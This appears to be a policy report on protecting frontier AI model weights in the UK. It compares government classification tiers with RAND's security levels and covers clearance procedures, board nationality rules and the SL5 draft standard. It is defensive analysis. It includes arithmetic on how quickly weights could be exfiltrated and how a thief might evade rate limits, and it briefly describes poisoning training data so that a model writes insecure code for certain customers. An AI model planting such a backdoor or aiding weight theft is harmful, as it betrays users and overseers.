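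A model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each occupies one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Stealing a copy over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, which is ordinary for an office, would take about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 9.3 days. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double both times, and compressing it to half a byte would halve them. These figures assume that the thief has the whole link and that nothing interrupts the transfer.

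In the first case, a theft could start and finish in one evening. In the second, the security team would have more than a week to notice it, but only if someone was watching, and weekends are an obvious gap. Between 6pm on Friday and 8am on Monday, a thief could transfer the whole terabyte at a steady 36 megabits per second, which might not stand out on a busy network.

A speed limit also has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined. If the lab allowed each account 10 megabits per second, a thief with ten accounts could finish the transfer in about 22 hours. A patient thief could instead send the data at 1 megabit per second over about 93 days, so the lab should also count the total volume that leaves over weeks and months.

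The bandwidth limit belongs at the edge of the system that holds the weights. A limit on the London office's general internet connection would not slow the intruder in Texas, and at 10 megabits per second it would leave hundreds of staff with only enough capacity for a handful of video calls. RAND suggests that labs develop physical limits on the bandwidth between weights and the outside world, as one of its more advanced measures. A physical limit is better than a software setting because an intruder with an administrator's password could change the setting.

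The most useful control on remote access from London to an American data centre would be several thousand miles from the site that a UK accreditor had cleared. The accreditor could at least make clearance conditional on evidence that the control existed, if the parent company agreed to provide it.

The lab would also have to change how its London staff work. A tight limit would hardly affect people who only read a model's answers, since about 200 answers of a thousand words each could leave every second at 10 megabits per second. It would have a much greater effect on researchers who study a model's internal workings. If a model had 100 layers and produced 10,000 two-byte values in each layer for every word it read, a thousand-word document would generate 2 gigabytes of data, which would take nearly half an hour to reach London. The researchers could avoid the wait by running their analysis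 where the weights are stored and sending only the results to London. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to read all its weights.

Bandwidth limits do not stop someone from copying weights onto a portable drive. A fast drive writing one gigabyte per second could copy the same terabyte in about 17 minutes, so rooms with direct access to the weights would also need controls on ports and bags. Bandwidth limits also do not protect the know-how behind a model, because engineers can remember it.

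## Matching UK classification tiers to security levels for model weights

To decide how strongly a lab should protect its weights, British officials would start from their three classification tiers, while people who work on AI security mostly use RAND's levels, SL1 to SL5. The two scales match fairly well on the attackers they assume but poorly on most other things, so a contract that treated TOP SECRET and SL5 as equivalent would leave large gaps.

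### What the three tiers protect against

The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy*, last updated in August 2024, sets out the current rules. Each tier has minimum controls, which organisations may exceed. Background checks on staff also become more thorough at each higher tier.

A leak of OFFICIAL information should cause no more than moderate damage, for example to the economy or critical infrastructure, although in exceptional cases it could endanger a life. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance 1.5* compares the threat at this tier to that faced by a large UK private company. Foreign intelligence services may well attack, but the government has chosen not to pay for assured protection against their best methods. Departments use good commercial products, follow the NCSC's advice on setting them up, and lock papers away.

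SECRET is for information whose loss could threaten someone's life or seriously damage national security, the economy or relations with allies. Departments keep it on separate, accredited networks with gateways that control everything entering or leaving, and they generally store files locally rather than in the cloud. Anyone who carries SECRET papers out of the building needs recorded approval and a sealed, tamper-evident container. These controls should resist capable states, but the Cabinet Office warns that they give no assured protection against the most capable ones, which can succeed "if they are motivated to do so".

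A leak of TOP SECRET material could do exceptionally grave damage, such as threatening the country's internal stability or harming the economy for years. Officials assume that hostile states will prioritise this material and combine human spies with technical attacks over long periods. Security at this tier therefore aims to prevent unauthorised access altogether, whereas at SECRET it aims to detect and resist attacks. The government's strongest grade of encryption protects TOP SECRET material, staff check every document against a register each year, and senior managers allow it out for remote working only as an exception.

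### Who could classify a private model

Under the policy, whoever has authority over creating or distributing the information (the "information creator") chooses its tier. Only the organisation the information came from can change the marking later, but other people can challenge it if they give reasons.

The policy covers anything that people create, handle or send in their work for the government, including work by contractors, who have separate guidance in the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications* collection. It does not extend to a company's own work. If an Anthropic engineer labelled a file of Claude's weights SECRET, the label would have no official effect. Ministers could not use the policy to classify the file either, however dangerous the model, because it is an administrative scheme with no statutory force. (The criminal law on protected information is separate.)

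Besides commissioning a model, a department could bring one under the policy by accepting a copy from a lab, because the Cabinet Office applies the same rules to assets that outsiders entrust to the government. If AISI held the weights of Gemini, officials would have to protect that copy and could presumably mark it SECRET. The policy would not cover Google's own copies.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

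RAND built its scale in 2024 from interviews with experts in government, the security industry and AI labs. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting exposed passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level is a set of measures that should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

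The table gives RAND's definitions as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The last column is an inference from the attackers that the Cabinet Office and RAND each describe. Neither appears to have published a conversion between the UK tiers and RAND's security levels.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Nearest UK tier |
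|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | OFFICIAL |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1m | Between OFFICIAL and SECRET |
| SL4 | Leading state, standard operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10m | SECRET |
| SL5 | Most capable state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1bn | TOP SECRET |

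The insiders at SL3 are an exception to these figures. They have much less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they already have access.

Stealing a frontier model through an SL4 attack would cost far less than training one. RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200m for training Google's Gemini Ultra, which is now an old model. A state that spent the full $10m on stealing a similar model would pay about a twentieth of that. The leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations of this size a year, so a frontier lab could face one without being any state's top priority.

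### Testing the match row by row

SL1 has no counterpart among the tiers. It should stop a hobbyist with $1,000, and even OFFICIAL calls for more than that.

SL2 and OFFICIAL look similar in practice because both rely on good commercial products, trained staff and prompt software updates. But RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, while the Cabinet Office assumes an insider threat at every tier. A lab at SL2 might therefore be protected against a freelance hacker but not against an unhappy employee who steals the weights.

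SL3 has no good match, because OFFICIAL is too weak and SECRET is more restrictive than SL3 requires. The Cabinet Office expects most criminal groups to be a threat at OFFICIAL, but the electronic controls there only have to protect against automated or opportunist attacks. SL3 is meant to stop ten professionals working for months on one target. SECRET controls should stop such a team, but they also bring a separate network, which SL3 doesn't require.

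SL4 and SECRET are the closest match. Both should withstand a foreign state's routine operations, but neither is guaranteed to stop a top-priority one. SL4 lets the weights serve outside users, as long as data leaves through specialised hardware that limits how fast it can flow. The SECRET baseline relies on isolation instead and has no such limit, because it was written mainly for documents, and a spy can take a valuable document in a fraction of a second.

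RAND supports matching Top Secret to SL5, since it asks for SL5 protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material with extra access restrictions. Governments run top secret networks every day, yet RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. This is probably partly because an AI lab has to protect thousands of chips that continuously use the full model weights, along with software that researchers keep rewriting.

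These two upper rows are also less certain than the others. Some experts RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

### Where the comparison fails

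A top secret system can be cut off from the internet because its few users all have clearances, but a commercial lab earns its money by letting millions of members of the public send requests to its models. RAND found that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was not feasible, and its SL5 design makes an exception to full isolation for models in public use.

If a model's weights were classified, officials would also have to decide whether each answer was classified before letting it leave the network. Someone who collects enough answers can train a rough imitation of the model, a technique called distillation, and a model trained on secret documents may repeat parts of them. Officials could review answers for a few dozen analysts but not for a public chatbot.

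The two scales also use different criteria. UK classification depends mainly on how much harm a leak would do to the country, while RAND's security levels depend on which attackers the lab wants to keep out, a choice RAND leaves to others. Suppose a foreign state were willing to spend $10m to steal a model that is very good at ordinary office work. The lab would need SL4 to stop it, but the harm to Britain might be moderate, which points to OFFICIAL. A small model for designing toxins could do far more harm but attract fewer thieves, because few people would know about it.

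Neither the UK classification tiers nor RAND's security levels fully cover sabotage. An attacker could slip false data into a model's training so that it later wrote insecure code for certain customers, without copying anything. RAND limited its 2024 study to theft. The UK harm tests mention loss and misuse, but the baseline controls mostly govern who can see, carry or send information. Keeping unauthorised people off the machines also helps prevent sabotage, but a lab could follow all of these controls without ever checking its training data.

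The UK system has an advantage over RAND's original levels, which cover only weights, because its tiers also cover know-how. They apply to information in any form, and discussing SECRET matters outside an approved area counts as a security breach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added five parallel levels to RAND's for what they call algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. They identified 44 ways to obtain these insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and questioning former employees. The experts they consulted worried most about people, including staff who give something away in casual conversation.

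The main proposed remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. The top two levels could also restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would affect daily work more than a locked server room does. A lab that thinks spies are more likely to target its weights than its insights can set different levels for them, for instance SL4 for weights and SL2 for insights.

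### Choosing a tier for a model that can hack

Suppose a British government department hires a lab to retrain a commercial model on reports of unrepaired security flaws in the power and water networks. The department wants help finding more flaws of the same kind. The finished model is very good at finding them, and can also write working attacks.

The department commissioned the work, so it would decide the classification. Each flaw report might be only OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The Cabinet Office advises that combining data does not usually change the classification of the parts, but that the combined set may need a higher tier if it reveals connections between them. This model was trained on all the reports together and can act on them, so the case for a higher tier is strong.

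Serious damage to critical infrastructure is one of the harms listed at SECRET. For TOP SECRET, the department would need to expect graver harm, such as a long national blackout. It should also consider what a thief would gain. If an equally good hacking model were already free to download, most of the harm added by a theft would come from the flaw reports, and the department could lower the tier once engineers had repaired the flaws.

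SECRET therefore looks right. The baseline was not written for AI models, so the department would want to add measures from RAND's SL3 and SL4:

| Area | SECRET baseline | Useful additions from RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Separate and accredited, with controlled gateways | Hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| Access | Vetted staff with a need to know | Software that lets staff use the model but makes copying the weights difficult |
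| Portable drives | Encryption, recorded approval and sealed containers | No personal devices near the machines |
| Disposal | Approved equipment, with a record of destruction | A register of all copies, so that none is missed |
| Tampering | No specific control for models | Frequent comparison of systems with a known good version |
| Testing | Accreditation against the SECRET threat | Regular attempts by the lab's own team to steal the weights |

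If intelligence showed that a leading state had made this model a top priority, these additions might not be enough, and the department would have to consider TOP SECRET. Engineers at the power companies would need clearances and access to the separate network to use the model.

### What the labs have promised

The labs set their own security targets in voluntary safety frameworks, which link precautions to what a model can do. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, though it adopted only the principles behind the levels and not the specific measures. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that give substantial help with serious cyber-attacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The SL2 target for models that help with cyber-attacks was two levels below SL4, the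 nearest match to SECRET.

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It aimed to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, a level of protection close to SL3, and it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. It did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so an assessor should check whether those exclusions still apply.

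OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 divides dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" and requires stronger security for models that reach either level. It describes the kinds of controls OpenAI would use at High, such as layered defences and restricted access, but does not tie them to a RAND level. OpenAI had not yet defined adequate security for Critical, and committed to halting development of any model that reached that level until it had.

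There is little public evidence of how well any of this works. None of the three labs appears to have published an outside auditor's finding that it meets a particular RAND level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow the practices at the lower levels, while the warning about hostile states from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI, suggests that developers fall short of SL4. Both views are consistent with the labs being around SL2 or SL3, but this is a rough guess, and the labs may differ.

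### The draft standard for SL5

RAND described SL5 but did not write a full standard for it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to write one. Its participants include AI lab decision-makers, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on slow jobs such as constructing buildings and redesigning chips.

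The lab would do its development on a network with no outside connection. Inside this network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code could run. A physical limit on bandwidth would slow any theft, and staff would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. The buildings would meet the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off.

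Unlike RAND in 2024, Thiergart and colleagues set out to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy. They would hold new outside data in an isolated area until software and people had checked it for hidden attacks. They admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect such attacks by a skilled adversary.

A London office could join the network over links encrypted by two devices in series, each from a different supplier, but the lab would have to build the office to the same American rules. London researchers could then run experiments while the weights remained in a US enclave. The drafters list as an open question whether any long-distance link would be safe from a top-tier state. If none would be, training one model across several distant sites may become impractical.

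Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the building, whereas an FSC depends on government approval. The lab would also run its own five-grade vetting system, although the drafters doubt that private vetting can be thorough enough and suggest that labs may need government help.

Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the draft. Being acknowledged does not mean that they endorse all of it, and the draft contains no commitment from any of the three labs to reach SL5.

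NIST, the US government's standards agency, has published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, which the law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) summarises. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

### Getting labs to follow a standard

A security standard does little if labs can ignore it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another group of RAND researchers (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American schemes that make companies in risky industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, follow security rules. The schemes worked less well when they lacked a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance or penalties for failure.

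The researchers then compared four options for AI. A law that imposed standards on all developers of high-risk models scored highest for security and compliance, but would burden companies most. Making security a condition of selling to the federal government came second on both. An industry certification scheme scored lower because companies could stay out with few consequences, and voluntary cooperation with the government scored lowest. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, since none of these schemes yet existed for AI.

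UK site clearance is closest to the federal sales option, because a lab has to follow the rules only if it wants classified work. Mitch and colleagues point out that if officials set the requirements too high, a lab may turn down the contract, and then the requirements protect nothing. This weakness would apply in London too. A frontier lab with plenty of commercial customers could easily turn down a modest British contract, particularly if it meant rebuilding part of a new office.

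## Getting a London site cleared to hold classified material

A lab can get a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) only if a sponsor gives it a contract that brings SECRET material into its own building. No public record shows that any of the three labs has such a contract in Britain. Google's cloud business, a sister company of Google DeepMind, does have one, worth £400m, for SECRET-level computing.

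The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2023) sets out the procedure for defence contracts. Version 1.4, from March 2024, appears to be the latest. The ministry's running list, *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), updated on 2 December 2026, includes no newer notice on the subject.

### From the first meeting to the tender

The sponsor usually starts by talking to possible suppliers. A lab without a clearance can join these talks, but officials may not send it anything marked above OFFICIAL. They can show or describe such material to suitably checked staff on government premises, and must warn the staff that the Official Secrets Act and the National Security Act apply. The sponsor should explain as clearly as it can which parts of the job are secret, so that the lab can estimate what security will cost.

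When the sponsor draws up its list of bidders, it must not favour companies that already hold an FSC, since the others could challenge the decision in court. This rule helps the labs, which would be competing with defence companies that have had cleared sites for decades.

If a company needs to hold SECRET papers on its own premises to prepare a bid, the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) checks the company and can award a provisional Facility Security Clearance (FSC). ISAC may also inspect the building, to a standard that depends on how much risk the sponsor will accept for that tender. The ministry would prefer to keep the papers at a site it has already approved, so a lab might have to read them there. If the bid doesn't require SECRET papers on site, the lab can compete without an FSC, but the tender documents must state that the winner will need one.

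The sponsor sends the security aspects letter with the tender, giving a marking for each classified part of the job. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026), the supplier's security duties take legal effect only once it has them in writing, and the supplier must sign an acknowledgement before starting work. It can query a marking without harming its position. The sponsor reviews the letter at least once a year and whenever the contract changes, and writes a new one for each new contract. A detailed letter is usually marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, because a list of a project's secrets would help a spy.

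### Checks, named staff and approval

A winning bidder without an FSC fills in the Government Industry Security Assurance form, and ISAC asks outside organisations about the company's competence and reliability. The supplier must be registered at Companies House, and its board must meet a nationality rule. An American parent would therefore normally bid through a British subsidiary. OpenAI already has one that takes public contracts. The University of Kent's *AI platform for use by Staff and Students* (2026) records an award of about £3.3m before VAT to OpenAI UK Ltd.

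ISAC then appoints an adviser, who reviews the building, the management and the security procedures and tells the company what to improve. The company also has to give particular people responsibility for security:

| Role | Main duties | When a site needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Board Level Contact | Takes responsibility for security on the board and backs the controllers | Always |
| Facility Security Controller | Runs security day to day, writes the site's instructions and reports breaches | Always; full time at large suppliers |
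| Personnel Security Controller | Decides which employees to put forward for vetting and records their clearances | Always; may be the same person as the Facility Security Controller |
| Cyber Security Officer | Checks compliance and manages cyber incidents | Always |
| Crypto Custodian | Looks after government encryption keys and equipment | Only if the site holds them |
| Atomic Liaison Officer | Protects nuclear information marked ATOMIC | Only if the work involves it |

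The people in the first three roles must be British nationals (dual nationals qualify) and must obtain and keep a security clearance. A head of security in San Francisco could advise them but could not run the site from there.

Google DeepMind might have trouble meeting a more basic requirement, that the Personnel Security Controller be an employee of the supplier. DeepMind's accounts indicate that other Alphabet companies employ its workforce. Alphabet would have to decide which of its British companies should sign the contract, and that company would need suitable staff and control of the building.

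Once everything is in place, ISAC writes to the site to confirm the FSC and tells the local police Special Branch and counter-terrorism security advisers. If the checks raise concerns about the company or a director, ISAC weighs the risk, consults other authorities and records its reasons, but it may be unable to share them on national security grounds. A rejected lab might never find out what it needed to fix. The sponsor would then choose another bidder or run the tender again.

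The ministry can award the contract only after ISAC has granted the FSC. Before any secret work begins, the ISAC adviser returns to brief the Board Level Contact and the Facility Security Controller and to assess the risks of that job. The adviser may ask for further measures, such as new barriers or alarms. The policy sets no time limit for the whole process, so a lab could not safely promise its researchers a start date.

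### Who pays, who inspects and what happens at the end

ISAC doesn't charge for accreditation. The lab pays for any changes to its building, computers and administration. It can include the cost of security measures in its bid, so the department may pay much of the bill through the contract price. But because the lab needs the FSC before the contract is signed, it would probably have to spend the money upfront, and could lose that money if ISAC refused the clearance.

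The ministry warns that leaving security until late in a building project can lead to rushed, expensive alterations. OpenAI expects to move into its new King's Cross office in 2027, so a secure room would be cheaper to include in the plans now than to add later. Clearing its present office first would make little sense unless the contract were urgent, because the clearance would not transfer to the new one.

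After approval, ISAC visits every two years if the site holds material up to SECRET, and every year if it holds TOP SECRET. A frontier lab might double its staff and replace most of its computers in two years. The lab must immediately report changes that might affect security, including changes to its accommodation, IT and security controllers, so security between visits depends heavily on how conscientious the Facility Security Controller is. ISAC also repeats its company checks if the supplier's ownership or executive board changes. After a serious lapse, the company can lose money, the contract or its clearance, and can be prosecuted.

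When the contract ends and the lab no longer needs the classified material, the sponsor has it removed or securely destroyed. The sponsor also collects any security equipment it lent and tells ISAC that the work has finished. A lab without another such contract would presumably lose its clearance. It could keep its strong doors and security staff, but ISAC would no longer have a reason to inspect them.

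### The defence and security work the labs already have

Google Cloud's contract is the closest any of the three groups has publicly come to this kind of work. The ministry awarded it on 8 September 2025, and work began in early October, according to *Military Intelligence* (Pollard, 2026), a defence minister's written answer to Parliament. In another answer, Pollard described it as providing SECRET-level cloud hosting and data services across defence for at least five years. The ministry and Google are developing the system together and aimed to make it generally available across the ministry in 2026 (Pollard, 2025, *Armed Forces*). The government's press release, *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*, presented the deal as a way to share classified information with the United States.

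The system is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Google Cloud (2025) announced that it would hire a specialist team in the UK to manage the technology, and that the ministry would be able to add Google's AI tools. The announcement does not mention DeepMind. If those tools include Gemini, which DeepMind helped to build, the model could run on a SECRET network without anyone clearing DeepMind's offices.

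Google Cloud may not need an FSC for all of this work either, because the public documents do not specify whether the machines are on its premises or the ministry's.

Earlier, in June 2023, Google Cloud signed a memorandum on cloud computing and AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research organisation (Google Cloud, 2023).

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have any published UK defence or security contracts. The examples of government work in Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, are civil: Anthropic is developing an assistant for the GOV.UK website, and OpenAI is working with the Ministry of Justice. This work is unlikely to involve SECRET material.

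The public record is probably incomplete. According to *Defence* (Pollard, 2026), the Ministry of Defence awarded only two AI contracts between July 2024 and January 2026, but many of its other contracts included some AI. A defence company could also build a lab's model into its own product without the lab's name appearing in the contract notice.

### Choosing a sponsor

The Ministry of Defence is the most realistic sponsor, probably through Dstl. AI labs are well suited to research contracts, and when a supplier without a clearance wins a contract that needs an FSC, Dstl routinely starts sponsoring one for the site where the work will take place. The main obstacle may be that labs don't want the work. Many DeepMind staff object to military work, and the process can't start unless a lab chooses to take a contract. Pollard (2026), in *Armed Forces*, told Parliament that the ministry "does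 not compel companies outside of contracts".

An intelligence agency might have a stronger need, for example if it wanted a model to search large amounts of intercepted messages. Each department or agency is responsible for accrediting its own suppliers, so the agency might not involve ISAC and could use unpublished procedures. Much of the material would probably be TOP SECRET. The agency might prefer to bring the lab's engineers into its own secure buildings.

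Other departments would need SECRET work for a lab to do before they could sponsor an FSC, so a department that only wants a chatbot for public services has no grounds to sponsor one. The Cabinet Office may have the best case, because it took over the AI Security Institute from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, and some of the institute's test results might need a SECRET marking.

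A lab could also come in under a company that already holds an FSC and a defence contract. The Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) describes how this works:

1. The main contractor consults the ministry's project team, then holds first talks with the lab without discussing anything SECRET.
2. If the lab seems capable, the contractor sends the project team a form called the F1686, with a copy to ISAC. The contractor also arranges checks for the few lab employees, normally two, with whom it will discuss the work.
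3. The project team approves or refuses the subcontract, and ISAC starts the FSC procedure for the lab's site.
4. The contractor sends SECRET material only after the lab has a full FSC. A provisional one is not enough.

The F1686 requires details of the lab's parent company, its directors and anyone who owns more than a fifth of its shares. For directors, this includes place of birth, nationality and addresses over the past five years. The lab normally returns all the classified material to the main contractor at the end of the job.

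Palantir, an American data analysis company, is one possible main contractor. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) covers software that supports military decisions "across classifications". The notice does not show whether Palantir has an FSC, but a lab's model could be useful in this sort of contract. Google Cloud could bring in DeepMind in the same way. The lab would not need to win its own defence contract, but it would depend on another company's, perhaps a competitor's.

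Overseas governments that have a security agreement with the UK can also sponsor a British site, and the British authorities can accredit it on their behalf. The United States is the obvious candidate. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the US Defense Department's classified network (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026). Google later agreed to let the department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) lists seven companies with Pentagon agreements, and Anthropic is not among them.

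These agreements put models on American networks, which does not require a cleared room in London. The US would have reason to sponsor one only if it needed London researchers to work on classified material in their own office, and it could usually find suitable people closer to home.

### An example with one secure room

Suppose Dstl wants a model that can identify foreign radars. It has SECRET recordings of radar signals, with notes by its analysts, and hires a lab to fine-tune a commercial model on them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model, called the base model, further on a particular kind of data. The lab sets up a locked room in its London office with computers that have no outside connection. ISAC grants an FSC for the site, limited in practice to this room. An engineer brings in a copy of the base model on a portable drive, and a few vetted researchers start work.

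The security aspects letter would largely determine which of the resulting files the lab had to treat as classified. A sensible one might lead to this arrangement:

| Asset | Where it is | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Radar recordings and analysts' notes | In the room | SECRET |
| Fine-tuned weights, including snapshots and backups | In the room | SECRET |
| Answers and test results | In the room | SECRET if they reveal what the recordings contain; otherwise possibly lower |
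| Copy of the base model used for the job | In the room | Not secret in itself, but protected by the room and hard to take out again |
| All other copies of the base model | Other offices and data centres | Outside the clearance |
| General training software | In the room and on the lab's ordinary network | Outside the clearance, except for any changes that reveal secret data |

The fine-tuned weights need their own line in the letter. Even if the model never repeated its training data, a thief could use it to learn which radars Britain can recognise. If the letter listed only "recordings and reports", the lab and Dstl could easily disagree later about how to treat the weights. That line should also cover every future snapshot, because a training run may produce several in a day and officials could not amend the contract each time.

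The ministry's guidance on security aspects letters uses a comparable example, a radio transmitter that is not secret in itself but works on a SECRET frequency. During manufacture, the factory has to protect only the parts that would reveal the frequency, but the finished transmitter is SECRET. The base model is like one of the harmless parts, because nobody could learn anything about Dstl's recordings by examining it until fine-tuning adds the secret information.

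The clearance does not cover the copies elsewhere, because they contain none of Dstl's secrets and are not at the cleared site. The ministry's standard conditions for OFFICIAL work also let suppliers keep using documents they produced outside the contract. A contract for SECRET work would probably follow the same principle, because otherwise few companies would risk bringing their own technology to it.

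### When the contract should name the base model

The base model in this example is still worth protecting. Labs often fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights alone and training a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. In one common method, the adapter for a square table of weights with *d* rows and *d* columns has 2*dr* numbers, where *r* is a small number the researchers choose. If *d* is 10,000 and *r* is 16, the adapter has 320,000 numbers and the original table has 100 million. At that ratio, the adapter for a 200-gigabyte base model would be only about 640 megabytes, which would fit easily on a memory card.

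The adapter holds what the model learned from the recordings, but it is of little use without the right base model. If the lab keeps the base model private, a thief has to steal both files, and the base model is on ordinary commercial systems that ISAC never inspects. If the lab started from a model with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the thief has to steal only the adapter. Dstl should therefore find out who else can get the base model before deciding how to guard the adapter.

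Dstl could ask the lab to protect the base model as well. The most drastic way would be to mark every copy SECRET, but no lab is likely to agree to that for a model it sells. A more realistic contract would name the exact version used, require the lab to keep a register of its copies and set a minimum standard for guarding them, perhaps RAND's SL3. The copies would still be outside the FSC, and Dstl would need a right to see evidence of compliance from wherever the lab stored them, including the United States.

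Both sides should also agree in advance how to treat know-how gained from classified work. For example, a researcher working on SECRET data in the secure room might discover that presenting data in a certain order makes training much cheaper, and want to use the same method on the lab's next commercial model. Even if the discovery reveals nothing about radar, the researcher would have to ask Dstl before using it there, unless the letter makes clear that general training methods are not classified.

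At the end of the contract, Dstl would take the fine-tuned model, and the lab would have to hand over or destroy its own copies, including snapshots and backups. It would probably have to do the same with the copy of the base model in the room, because that copy had been on the same machines as the recordings. The lab would lose nothing, as it would have identical copies of the base model elsewhere.

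Dstl might also be able to do without a London room. Once the ministry's SECRET cloud has suitable chips and software, the lab could supply the base model and send its vetted researchers to fine-tune it from a government building. Dstl would get the same radar model, probably sooner.

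## Passing the ownership and board test under a US parent

A company with an American parent can get a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), but at least half of its UK board must be British. The main UK companies of Google DeepMind and OpenAI appear to have no directors who count towards that half. Their parents could fix this by appointing new directors, but it would be much harder to give those directors any say over the models, which the parents run and probably own.

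### Who counts as a British director

Under the Ministry of Defence's clearance policy, at least half the board must be British nationals who legally live in the UK. Dual nationals count if one of their nationalities is British, subject to restrictions that the policy does not list. If the board is split evenly, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may ask for a British majority if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure or brings particularly large amounts of classified material onto the premises.

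Each director has to meet both the nationality and residence conditions. Two former directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited, the lab's main British company, would not have counted because each met only one. Companies House, the UK's company register, records one as British but living in Ireland, and the other as Irish but living in England.

A company can meet the rule with either its board of directors or a "UK management board". The policy does not define the second term, but it presumably means a group that runs the British business under directors who may live abroad.

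The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) must make sure the company meets the minimum for as long as it holds the clearance. If a board of four had two British members and one of them resigned, only one of the remaining three would be British, and the company would be in breach.

### The boards on the register

| Company | Directors | Date of record | Directors who count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | An Irish national living in Ireland and an American living in the US | November 2025 | 0 of 2 |
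| DeepMind Holdings Limited, its immediate parent | An Irish national living in Ireland and an American living in the US | February 2025 | 0 of 2 |
| OpenAI UK Ltd | OpenAI, L.L.C., an American company, and an American living in the US | January 2026 | 0 of 2 |
| Anthropic Limited | Not established | None | Unknown |

DeepMind's accounts, signed in July 2025, list the same two directors as the register. The American joined the board on 24 January 2014, the day Demis Hassabis and the other founders left it. Hassabis is British, but in November 2025 he was still not a director of this company, and his new title of chairman of Google DeepMind would not make him one. The board would also have failed the test just before Google took over, because only two of its six members were British nationals living in the UK.

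Alphabet may have changed the board since November 2025, so a sponsor should check the live Companies House register, which is free, and ask the directors about any other nationalities, because a dual national's entry may show only one. DeepMind Holdings is also a British company, but Companies House records showed no qualifying director on its board either.

The details for OpenAI come from Endole's *Openai UK Ltd*, a commercial copy of the register. One director, OpenAI, L.L.C., is a company, which English law allows as long as at least one director is a person. It is very unlikely to count as a British national living in the UK. The other director, who joined in March 2024 according to Companies House, is American. The recent filings listed in CorpSignals' *Openai Uk Ltd*, which run to March 2026, show no new appointment.

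Anthropic Limited could pass or fail the test. The Companies House overview shows that Anthropic formed the company in January 2023 and registered it in the City of London, but the register lists directors on a separate page. A sponsor would need the directors' nationalities and countries of residence, and should not guess them from those of directors at the other two labs.

### Foreign control beyond the boardroom

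ISAC also has to consider foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A supplier is under FOCI whenever a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that may harm UK national security. The power can be direct or indirect, and it counts even if nobody has used it.

All three labs' British companies almost certainly meet this definition, because a parent can normally replace a subsidiary's directors or close it down. The policy is hard to apply literally because it requires ISAC to ensure that foreign owners cannot exert FOCI, yet a sole owner always has the power the definition describes. The policy also sets board rules specifically for foreign-owned suppliers, so in practice ISAC must accept arrangements that reduce the risk without removing it.

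ISAC reviews five factors, which cover the supplier, its foreign owner and the owner's government. The right-hand column is an inference about the labs.

| Factor | How it might apply |
|---|---|
| Evidence of economic or government espionage against the UK | Probably a minor concern, because the US is a close intelligence ally |
| Any record of unauthorised technology transfer or of enforcement action | ISAC would need to look at each group's export history |
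| Type and sensitivity of the assets at the site | Depends on the contract; one room of SECRET recordings is easier to accept than a large TOP SECRET archive |
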